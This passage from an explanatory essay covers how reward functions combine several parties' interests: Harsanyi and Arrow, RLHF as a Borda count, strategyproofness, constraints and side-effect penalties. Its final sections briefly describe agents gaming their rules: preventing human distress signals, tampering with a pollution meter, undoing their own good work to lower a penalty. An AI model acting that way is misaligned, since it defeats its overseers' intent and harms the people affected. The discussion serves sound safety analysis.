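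The theorem requires the weights to stay the same in every situation but doesn't otherwise determine them, so they can be negative. Pitis chose the weak assumption of Pareto indifference partly so that a group could rank options against the wishes of a sociopath. If the group must also prefer any option that benefits somebody and harms nobody, every weight has to be positive.

Harsanyi's sum adds utilities, not money. If the sea-wall figures were millions of pounds, and each town's utility were the square root of its money, the lower walls would score 2 + 2 = 4 and a full wall about 3.2, so an equally weighted sum would choose the lower walls. The formula in DICE similarly makes extra consumption count for less as people get richer. But the sea-wall figures are already utilities, so each town would prefer the coin toss, worth 5 to it, to a lower wall worth 4. An agency that builds the lower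 walls overrules both towns, which is a serious point in Harsanyi's favour.

His argument is weaker when the parties disagree about the facts. Pitis points out that the theorem fails if the parties use different probabilities. It would not apply to two governments that disagree about how likely severe warming is. A designer could impose the agent's probabilities on everyone, which Pitis considers defensible, but the sum would then represent what the parties would want if they accepted the agent's forecasts.

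### Diamond's objection

With equal weights, a full wall for town A scores 10, and so does a coin toss between the towns. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, objected to treating such options as equally good. Many people would consider the toss fairer because it gives B the same chance as A, instead of no chance. Whatever the weights, Harsanyi's formula can never score a toss above both of its possible results, because the toss's score is the average of theirs.

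The objection is to applying one of the axioms, independence, to a group. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with snacks. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, because the chocolate is the same either way. This reasoning is convincing for one person's snacks but less so for two towns, because giving town A the wall on heads may be acceptable only if town B would have got it on tails.

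But although each town can expect 5 before the toss, afterwards one has 10 and the other has no wall. Someone who cares about how the towns end up may therefore prefer the lower walls. Three ways of scoring the options give three different rankings.

| Way of scoring | Full wall for A | Coin toss | Lower walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the towns' expected benefits | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Take the lower of the two expected benefits | 0 | 5 | 4 |
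| Take the expected benefit of whichever town ends up worse off | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The middle row measures fairness in expectation, which favours the toss and violates Harsanyi's independence assumption. The bottom row measures fairness in outcome and favours the lower walls. This measure violates Pareto indifference, another of his assumptions, because it scores the toss at 0 and a certain (5, 5) at 5, although both towns are indifferent between them.

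Philosophers and economists still disagree about which kind of fairness matters. *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* cites a paper by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve called "Decide as You Would with Full Information!", and the idea in that title favours the lower walls. If the agency knew that the coin would land heads, it would compare (10, 0) with (4, 4) and build the lower walls. It would also build them if it knew that the coin would land tails, so it seems odd to toss the coin only because nobody knows yet how it will land. Supporters of the toss reply that both towns would want it if asked in advance.

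The conflict matters less when the choice is repeated. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction for RL, between the utility of an average result and the average utility of individual results. Their example is a commuter choosing between a fast, expensive taxi and a slow, cheap train. A commuter with a monthly budget can judge a policy by its average over many trips, but one who must never be late has to judge every trip.

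If the agency faced the same choice 100 times and tossed a coin each time, the worse-off town would average about 4.6 per project, more than the 4 it would get from lower walls. Taking turns would give each town exactly 5. But a town may build only one sea wall in a century, and many other climate decisions are also hard to repeat.

### Rules that no standard reward can express

Standard RL uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for these rewards. They start with several rewards, each of which could represent one party, and a rule that ranks every policy by the parties' expected returns. They show that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the parties' rewards does too. A designer therefore can't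 use a Markovian reward to get a ranking that no weighted sum produces.

Their result needed a separate proof because Harsanyi's theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every possible gamble over them. An RL agent may face infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over them.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules that people might reasonably want. A single reward can express each rule only in what they call degenerate cases, where the rule has little or nothing to balance.

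| Rule | Example | When one reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the lowest expected return | Help the worse-protected town | The same party is worst off under every policy |
| Strict priority | Save lives, and use cost only to break ties | All the measures that vary rank policies identically or in exact reverse |
| Count the parties that reach a minimum | Bring as many countries as possible above an income floor | No choice of policy changes which parties reach it |
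| Raise one measure once another reaches a minimum | Raise profit once wages reach a set level | Every policy reaches the minimum, none exceeds it, or both measures rank policies identically |

The coin toss shows that no reward can follow the worst-off rule here. A full wall for A and a full wall for B both leave the worst-off town with 0, so a reward that followed the rule would have to give both walls the same score, r. A toss between them would then also earn r on average. But under the rule, the toss scores 5, which is higher than either wall.

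Skalse and Abate's version of the rule is fairness in expectation. It ranks the toss, which is certain to leave one town with nothing, above the lower walls. That might surprise a designer who chose the rule to protect the worst-off town.

Skalse and Abate also use a strict standard for expressing a rule, requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. If a designer only wanted one particular policy to rank highest, some reward would always achieve that, provided the policy picks a definite action in each state. The pay-for-lower-walls reward is an example. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre ones correctly. This is a good reason to require more than the correct top policy, but a reward that misranks only policies the agent will never consider could still work well. They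 leave open how much worse off people would be under the best available approximation.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Skalse and Abate, presented these results as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues instead set out exactly when the hypothesis holds. The preferences that make up a goal have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one further axiom about time. This last axiom makes it possible to split a total into separate rewards with a discount between them.

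The two papers are compatible. Fairness in expectation violates independence, so it falls outside the goals for which Bowling and colleagues say the hypothesis holds. The view that no sum of money makes up for the loss of an island also falls outside them, because it violates another axiom, continuity, which implies that a small enough chance of losing the island must be worth taking for the money. A theorem can't settle whether such views count as goals, because that is a dispute about ethics and the meaning of "goal".

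### Rewards that depend on the past

Fairness in outcome is easier to express as a reward. In the single choice about sea walls, rewards of 10, 10 and 8 would represent the sum. Rewards of 0, 0 and 4 represent fairness in outcome, and they also rank every possible coin toss correctly. Fairness in outcome becomes harder to express when an agent makes a series of decisions, because a fair decision today may depend on who benefited yesterday.

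*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task has one. In one of its counterexamples, as Bowling and colleagues describe it, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states.

For example, two teams may share a machine that has one morning session and one afternoon session. Either team can go first, but neither should have both sessions. Suppose a reward gives each combination of team and session a score, and both fair schedules have the same total, M. Together, the two unfair schedules use the same four scores, so their totals add up to 2M. At least one unfair schedule therefore scores M or more, and the reward can't rank both of them below the fair ones.

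The solution is to include in the state which team had the morning session. The reward can then be 1 for giving the afternoon to the other team. More generally, the agent can keep a running total of each party's benefits and receive a reward equal to any rise in the lowest total. If the totals start at zero and rewards aren't discounted, these rewards add up to the final total of the worst-off party. Bowling and colleagues give a general method: reward each step by how much it changes the value of the whole history so far. They warn that this may require remembering that entire history. A climate agreement that took account of every country's past emissions would need far longer records than two running totals.

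Memory also resolves a disagreement about risk. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent an aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward generally can't make an agent cautious about its total return, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned. For example, a firm with large reserves can survive a loss that would otherwise bankrupt it. If the state includes the earnings so far, the reward can take them into account.

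But even with complete records, fairness in expectation can't be written as a single reward, because the expected reward of a coin toss is still the average of the rewards for its outcomes. To pursue fairness in expectation with RL, Skalse and Abate suggest estimating each party's expected return separately and adjusting the policy to raise a smooth function of all of them, such as an approximation to the lowest. The agent would still learn by trial and error, but from several rewards instead of one.

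An agency that values fair tosses needs a memory too. Suppose the coin lands in favour of A. If the agency ignores the past, it faces the same choice between giving A the wall outright and tossing a coin, and it again prefers to toss. It could keep tossing forever and never build anything. To stop, it has to remember that B has already had a fair chance.

### Parties with different discount factors

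Even with an ordinary weighted sum, an agent can keep postponing its own plan if the parties discount the future differently. Pitis gives the example of an agent with two objectives, work and play, which could also be the interests of two people. At each step the agent either works or plays. Playing adds 0.5 to the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working adds 0.3 to the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the sums of the two returns are as follows.

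| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent gives the objectives equal weight again tomorrow, it faces the same choice and plays again. It never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table. A government that rebalanced the interests of impatient and patient voters every year could postpone emissions cuts in the same way, always intending to start the next year.

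The plan changes because today's sum gives tomorrow's work more weight than tomorrow's play. Today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the plan is to work. Tomorrow, when the weights are equal again, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth only 0.3.

To carry out its original plan, the agent has to multiply each party's weight by that party's discount factor at every step. If the parties start with equal weights, the patient party's share soon approaches 100% of the total weight.

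| Steps since the plan was made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient party's share of the weight | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 95% |

The last figure is 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵). Resetting the shares to 50 per cent at each step makes the agent revise its plan.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He adds to Harsanyi's assumptions that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's own preferences, which he calls dynamic consistency. He also requires the method to work whatever the parties' preferences are and to give every party some influence. No Markovian reward can then satisfy all the assumptions. For two parties with weights w₁ and w₂, the proof arrives at

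w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the parties' discount factors and γ is the group's. Since neither weight is zero, all three discount factors have to be equal.

A weighted sum works if the parties share a discount factor. DICE meets this condition by imposing one rate of time preference on everybody. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct time preference, which would justify DICE's approach, but leaves the question open.

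Otherwise, the agent can store one extra number for each party to track its shifting weight. This adds little overhead and makes the agent's plans consistent, but it also gives the people who made the first plan control over everything that follows. The impatient party might accept losing its influence over year five, since it cared little about year five when the plan was made. But by year five, it will care about the present as much as it ever did, and people born since the plan was made will have had no say. Pitis considers this a strong case against insisting on perfect consistency over long periods.

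Pitis proposes a compromise called "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes the shifted weights with fresh ones at each step. A parameter η (eta) sets the mixture, from η = 1, where the agent always follows its first plan, to η = 0, where it re-evaluates everything at each step. He tests this on a version of the example in which the agent's preferences gradually move towards playing once every ten steps.

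| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first decision-maker loses only about 3 per cent of the best possible value, and the agent still adapts to the later preferences. The loss is small partly because the first decision-maker discounts the distant future heavily. Someone who cared almost as much about the next century as about this year would lose more when later generations changed the plan. A designer who sets η for a climate agent is deciding how far today's voters can bind people in 2100, and Pitis offers no rule for choosing η.

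## Who decides how much each party counts?

Under the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A designer who gives every party a weight of 1 treats them equally only if a unit of reward means the same thing for each.

### Weights hidden in the units

A designer can multiply all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing any choice that party would make, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. The designer therefore can't tell from the party's choices how its units compare with anyone else's.

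Suppose a reward function adds up the benefits to a firm's owners and its neighbours. One policy gives the owners 9 and the neighbours 1, and a second gives 4 to each. The totals are 10 and 8, so the first policy scores higher. If the designer now records the neighbours' benefits in units a tenth of the size, their figures become 10 and 40, the totals become 19 and 44, and the second policy scores higher. This multiplies the neighbours' weight by ten, although nobody's situation or preferences have changed and the formula still appears to count both parties equally.

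In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write reward functions for a health programme. Scores for different aims were on very different scales, so they expressed each as a percentage change from the existing policy. This also weights the aims, because a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 50 per cent and a rise from 100 to 101 as only 1 per cent. They rescaled the scores for some other aims to run from 0 to 1. If a designer rescaled each party's scores this way, a party that might suffer a minor inconvenience would count as much as one that might lose its homes. Negishi weights also rescale utilities, so that an extra dollar counts the same in every region.

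People compare one person's gains and losses with another's all the time, as when a parent decides which of two crying children to pick up first. They use what they know about how a loss affects someone's life. A designer can use similar evidence, such as income or health, but has to decide which evidence matters.

### From the average to the minimum

Even when the units are comparable, a designer has to decide how much inequality matters. The power means are a family of welfare functions that express this with one number, p:

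Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the parties' benefits, which must be positive. The formula gives the average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the benefits' product, which economists call Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest benefit. The firm's two policies score as follows.

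| p | Welfare function | (9, 1) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 |

The preferred policy changes at p = 0.5. A lower p gives more weight to an extra unit for whoever has less. Under the first policy, a small gain for the neighbours counts 9^(1−p) times as much as the same gain for the owners, or 3 times as much at p = 0.5 and 9 times as much at p = 0. The DICE climate model's φ of 1.5 corresponds to p = −0.5, although DICE applies it to the average person in each period.

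Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that only the power means satisfy a standard list of conditions. These include counting all parties alike and keeping the ranking unchanged when everyone's benefits are multiplied by the same number. Rescaling only one party's benefits can still reverse the result, as the next table shows.

| Neighbours' figures | Winner by average | Winner by geometric mean | Winner by minimum |
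|---|---|---|---|
| As before | First policy | Second policy | Second policy |
| Multiplied by 10 | Second policy | Second policy | First policy |
| Increased by 10 | First policy | First policy | First policy |

Multiplying one party's figures by a constant doesn't change which policy wins under the geometric mean, because multiplying the neighbours' figures by 10 multiplies both policies' scores by √10. But the winner can depend on where each party's scale starts. If a factory pollutes the air, the neighbours' zero could be the air they breathe now or the clean air they had before the factory opened, and the two starting points can give different winners.

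The choice of welfare function doesn't always matter. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained language models on separate scores for principles such as factuality and empathy. He combined the scores in several ways, including the average, the minimum and the geometric mean, but couldn't distinguish the differences in results from noise. In the health programme, by contrast, Verma and colleagues found that the average and the minimum often selected very different reward functions. The two findings probably differ because an answer can be both factual and empathetic, while a health worker who phones one mother has less time to phone another.

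### Arrow's theorem

Sometimes a designer knows only how people rank the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two people and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
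- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent group preferences. If three people rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

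The theorem does not show that every group decision is arbitrary. Many groups have rankings that produce no such cycle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes critics who think it unreasonable to demand all the conditions at once. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising escape is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. If the parties' benefits are on a common scale, ranking options by their average benefit meets the equivalent of every condition. For example, the ranking of A and B then depends only on the benefits that A and B bring.

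Knowing how strongly each party feels isn't enough to pick a winner without a common scale. If the neighbours' scale is arbitrary, all three rows of the last table describe the same preferences, yet none of the three welfare functions picks the same winner in every row.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons are already combining people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers and pick the better one. A program called a reward model then learns a score r for each answer, usually by assuming that

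probability of choosing A over B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people actually want different things, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, given unlimited data and a model free to give each answer any score. This old voting rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others.

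Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

Suppose 51 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, and that every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
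|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, so the model predicts that 33 per cent of people would choose A over B. If the designer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 51 to 49. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's independence condition.

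C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B, since both groups rank it just below B. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that chatbots often produce many versions of one answer. The winner can then depend on how many versions are in the data. One correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity.

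A routine data-cleaning step can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A then wins both of its contests and comes first.

B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. Whether it is depends on how strongly people feel, which the rankings don't show. Both rows below fit the same rankings.

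| | Utility of A, B, C to the 51 | Utility of A, B, C to the 49 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much better overall | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 510 | 949 |
| A much better overall | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 902 | 541 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20 per cent each gain 20, showing it brings an average gain of 3.2. But users prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

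Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. With only one each, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe studies showing that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in the population. A designer could then apply any welfare function, including the geometric mean.

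Another approach, called a maximal lottery, picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of picking would win a majority on average. It gives each option a probability of one third in the three-person cycle and always picks A in the 51–49 example. Halpern and colleagues report that when people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, however slightly, no method using pooled comparisons can guarantee a much smaller worst-case loss of average utility. Standard RLHF can do at least twice as badly. Randomising seems more natural for a chatbot that answers millions of questions than for an agency building one sea wall.

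Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. A simple model of this kind can rank answer A below answer B even when everyone prefers A, since fitting the other comparisons may move its parameters in the opposite direction. To prevent this, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) allows a small correction to each answer's score. It measures how badly the model fits the people by the smallest correction needed to respect unanimous and majority preferences.

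### Parties who misreport

People who know how the rule works can try to manipulate it. In the example, the 51 supporters of A could pretend to prefer C to B. If 48 of them do so, B's average falls from 74.5 to 50.5 per cent and A wins with 51. If all 51 do so, C finishes just behind A on 50 per cent, although all 100 people actually prefer B to C.

When parties report numbers, exaggeration is even easier. A town that multiplies its expected flood damage by 10 gets ten times the weight in a sum. Rescaling every town's figures to run from 0 to 1 removes this advantage, but a town can then gain by understating how much it values its second choice. If it values three plans at 10, 6 and 0, it can report 10, 0 and 0, which gives its second choice no support.

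*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest labeller can ruin the result of one existing method. In the paper's example, the labeller claims to care strongly about a feature nobody values, which pulls the policy away from what the other labellers want.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Welfare can be low in either case, because the fixed person may want what everyone else hates, and both options may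 be nearly worthless.

One proposed partial solution uses medians. Suppose five people rate how much a policy should value clean air, and their ratings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Both the average and the median are 5. If the last person says 90 instead, the average rises to 21.2 but the median stays at 5. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It leaves only a small incentive to lie, and its results approach the best policy with more labellers and data.

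The guarantee holds only if policies can combine the relevant features in any proportion, so that more of one never means less of another. A fixed budget breaks this condition, since money spent on one town's sea wall can't pay for another's. The method is therefore least secure in disputes over a fixed budget, where parties have the most reason to exaggerate.

### Parties nobody can ask

Some parties never report anything, such as the mothers in the health programme that Verma and colleagues studied. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends them weekly voice messages, and health workers can phone only some of them to encourage them to listen. To set priorities for the calls, a user might type "prioritise agents with low income". A language model then writes candidate reward functions, and a simulation of 2,100 mothers shows who would benefit from each. In one case, a reward for helping low-income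 mothers also reduced the benefit to highly educated mothers, whom the request hadn't mentioned.

Verma and colleagues tried adding a request to leave the distribution of benefits otherwise unchanged. They compared having a language model choose the reward function with having a separate program score each candidate on every request and combine the scores with a welfare function.

| Method | Gain to groups named in the request | Unintended shift among others |
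|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model chooses, with the added request | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Separate scoring | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Separate scoring, with the added request | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to protect the others made little difference to them and eliminated the gain to the named groups. Scoring the protection separately cut the unintended shift by more than two thirds without reducing the gain. These results come from simulations, and the researchers had to generate some of the data on how mothers respond to calls. The added request to protect the others also preserves the existing distribution, even if it is unfair.

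Future people are harder to protect because they have no existing share to preserve. They can't label answers or correct forecasts of their needs, so training on pooled comparisons gives them weight only to the extent that today's labellers care about them. A designer can include them as a party with an estimated reward, but someone alive today has to make the estimate and set its weight.

A welfare function that protects the worst-off doesn't necessarily help them. If the economy keeps growing, people alive today are the poorest generation, and maximising the smallest benefit would rule out any sacrifice for the future. If warming makes later generations poorer than people today, the same function favours large sacrifices now. The recommended sacrifice therefore depends as much on the forecast as on the value of p.

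### A short list of policies

Few officials could say whether they want p to be 0.5 or −1, but many could choose between policies if they saw who gained from each. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a nearly best one for every p from minus infinity to 1.

Their method starts at a very low p and finds the best policy there. It then looks for a higher p at which that policy still achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score, such as 90 per cent. It finds a new best policy at that p and repeats until p reaches 1. The search doesn't need to check every value in between. A policy's power mean never falls as p rises, so if its score at the lower end of a range is at least 90 per cent of the best score at the upper end, the policy is good enough throughout the range.

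They tested this on a simulated taxi serving four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on ARMMAN's phone calls. The figures below show the lowest share of the best score that a portfolio achieved at any p they checked.

| Setting | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Largest portfolio tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 71% | 90% | 94% | 100% (5 policies) |
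| Health calls | 92% | 98% | 98% | 100% (7 policies) |
| Taxi routes | 66% | 61% | 97% | 99% (10 policies) |

Two policies picked at random achieved only 57 per cent for disaster aid and 55 per cent for health calls. The taxi results fell when the number of policies rose from one to two, which suggests that the guarantee is less reliable when training doesn't find the best policies. In all three settings, the method chose only from policies the researchers had already trained, so "best" means the best of those.

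An official can discuss two or three policies and a chart of who benefits much more easily than an exponent p. But someone must first decide which groups the chart includes and how to measure their benefits. Every power mean weights the parties equally, so varying p can't show what would happen if one party were given more weight. A policy that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible group score can still be very bad for one party.

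A chatbot doesn't always need a single policy. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. This works when people can receive different answers, but not for the level of carbon dioxide in the air or whether a firm closes a factory.

### Should politics set the weights?

There is a good case for setting each party's weight through political procedures, such as legislation or negotiation between a firm and its workers. Data can show what a flood does to a town, but not how much that town should count against a coal town that loses its jobs, and engineers have no special authority to decide this. Elected officials have to defend their decisions in public, and voters can replace them. A later parliament can also change the weights when it learns how they affect people.

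But political procedures have many of the problems described above. Future people can't vote, and neither can foreigners affected by a country's emissions. A majority can ignore a minority with much more at stake, so a vote among the college chatbot's users would leave out the Pell Grant just as training did. Parties exaggerate to legislators as well as to algorithms. Whoever draws up the options also has power, because in a Borda count the inclusion of C decides whether A or B wins. Since there is no world electorate, someone has to decide whether a climate agreement counts countries or people, which matters a great deal to a small island state.

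Legislators also tend to settle disputes with vague wording. A law that tells an agency to give "due regard" to workers and future generations may pass because each side reads it differently. An RL agent can't train on "due regard", so a programmer would have to replace it with numbers and decide how much each group counts, which the legislature avoided doing.

These objections are serious, but most apply at least as strongly to a designer who sets the weights privately. Future people have no vote on a software team either, and the public may never learn what the team decided. The objections are better reasons to improve the procedure, for instance by appointing someone to argue for future people, than to bypass it. Officials don't need to write the formula themselves. They could choose from a short list of policies, provided they also see the units, the groups left out and the results for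 each party, and can send the list back if it lacks an option they want.

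## Can limits, several measures or feedback repair a faulty reward?

The reward will probably be wrong somewhere, no matter how carefully officials choose its weights. Designers can try to contain the error by keeping some measures out of the total, limiting how much the agent may change, or correcting the reward as its effects appear.

### Keeping profit and smoke apart

Suppose the workshop earns a profit of 6 and makes 1 unit of smoke on a day when it runs its machine gently, and earns 10 and makes 5 units when it runs the machine hard. If the designer subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of smoke, the agent runs the machine hard every day when the penalty is below 1 and gently every day when it is above 1. A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can instead set a limit, such as an average of 3 units a day, and have the agent maximize profit within it. The best policy is then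 to run the machine hard on half the days and gently on the rest, for an average profit of 8 a day.

A common way to train such an agent is to let the price adjust itself after each day:

new price = old price + 0.1 × (smoke − 3)

If the price starts at 0.1, the agent runs the machine hard for five days while the price climbs by 0.2 a day. On the sixth day the price is 1.1, so the agent runs the machine gently and the price falls back to 0.9. From then on the two settings alternate. The designer doesn't have to set a price on smoke, because the method finds the price at which the limit just holds.

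But the workshop exceeded the limit for the first five days. That does no harm in a simulation, but an agent learning in a real town would pollute it while finding the right price. A limit on the average also permits extremes. Over 100 days, an average of 3 allows 99 days with 1 unit of smoke each and one day with 201. A designer who wants to prevent a single disastrous day needs to limit each day's smoke.

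Other methods estimate a separate return for each measure, then use a rule to choose an action from these estimates. Under a threshold rule, the agent discards every action whose expected injuries exceed a set level and takes the most profitable of the rest. Under a strict priority rule, it minimises injuries and uses profit only to break ties. Both methods keep the estimates separate because a single standard reward can express such rules only in trivial cases, as Skalse and Abate proved.

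Strict priority works badly when the first measure can take any value, since exact ties are rare. A plan that lowered the expected number of injuries by one in a million would be chosen however badly it did on the other measures. A threshold avoids this, but it treats all results on the safe side as equally good. Strnad and colleagues' survival reward had the same flaw, and their agent sometimes settled into a fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits.

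Thresholds are appealing when parties disagree because they can guarantee each party a minimum that can't be traded for profit, but these guarantees can conflict. If the agency building sea walls promised each town protection worth 5, no choice of walls would keep both promises, because the lower walls are worth only 4 to each town. Someone would have to decide which promise to break, or reduce both.

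### The nearest option that no rule forbids

If a rule blocks the highest-scoring plan, an optimiser takes the highest-scoring plan that the rule allows, which is often a close variant that does the same harm. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, cites a 2016 essay that named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". In his example, a designer sees that making as many paperclips as possible would have terrible results and adds a rule against human distress signals. The agent then has a reason to prevent the signals, even though people may still be distressed.

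Wells Fargo's employees did something similar without any AI when they faked their way past each new condition on the accounts they opened.

The objection is strongest against rules that forbid a particular method. A limit on all the smoke that leaves the workshop covers every way of making smoke, including ways nobody has thought of, though the agent could still gain by tampering with the meter or sending the dirtiest work elsewhere. The objection also matters less when the agent has few options, since an agent that can only switch a machine between two settings has no workaround to find.

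### Penalties for side effects

A designer can discourage large effects of any kind instead of listing forbidden ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that compares the likely states of the world with those expected if the agent had never existed, and penalizes the agent more as the difference grows. In other work, researchers have trained a program to learn the penalty from demonstrations.

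Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their model as theoretical support for avoiding impact. In their recommendation example, the agent's reward counts revenue (A) and engagement (B) but leaves out diversity (C) and well-being (D). Suppose A and B again start at 1 and C and D at 7, for a true utility of 16. If the reward also subtracts λ for every unit by which the agent lowers C or D, the agent's best results are as follows.

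| Penalty λ | A and B, each | C and D, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 19.0 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

A penalty of 0.1 still leaves the company worse off than when it started, and a penalty of 7 stops the agent from doing anything. A complete ban on side effects would also stop the agent, because revenue and engagement can grow only by taking users' attention from diversity and well-being.

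A ban works much better when some resources are unused. If C and D had started at 5 each, users would have had attention to spare, and the agent could have raised A and B from 1 to 5 without lowering anything else. Every gain in the proxy would also have raised utility, which would have gone from 12 to 20.

The table depends on somebody measuring diversity and well-being, which the company left out of the reward because they are hard to measure. A general penalty on changes of every kind avoids this problem, but it also penalizes the intended improvement. A successful climate agent would have enormous effects, including closed power stations, new forests and unemployed miners. The designer would need another list to exempt the welcome changes.

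Penalizing an agent for differences between the actual world and one in which it never existed can also give it a reason to undo its own good work. After the agent saves a town from a flood, for example, its penalty falls if the town later floods anyway.

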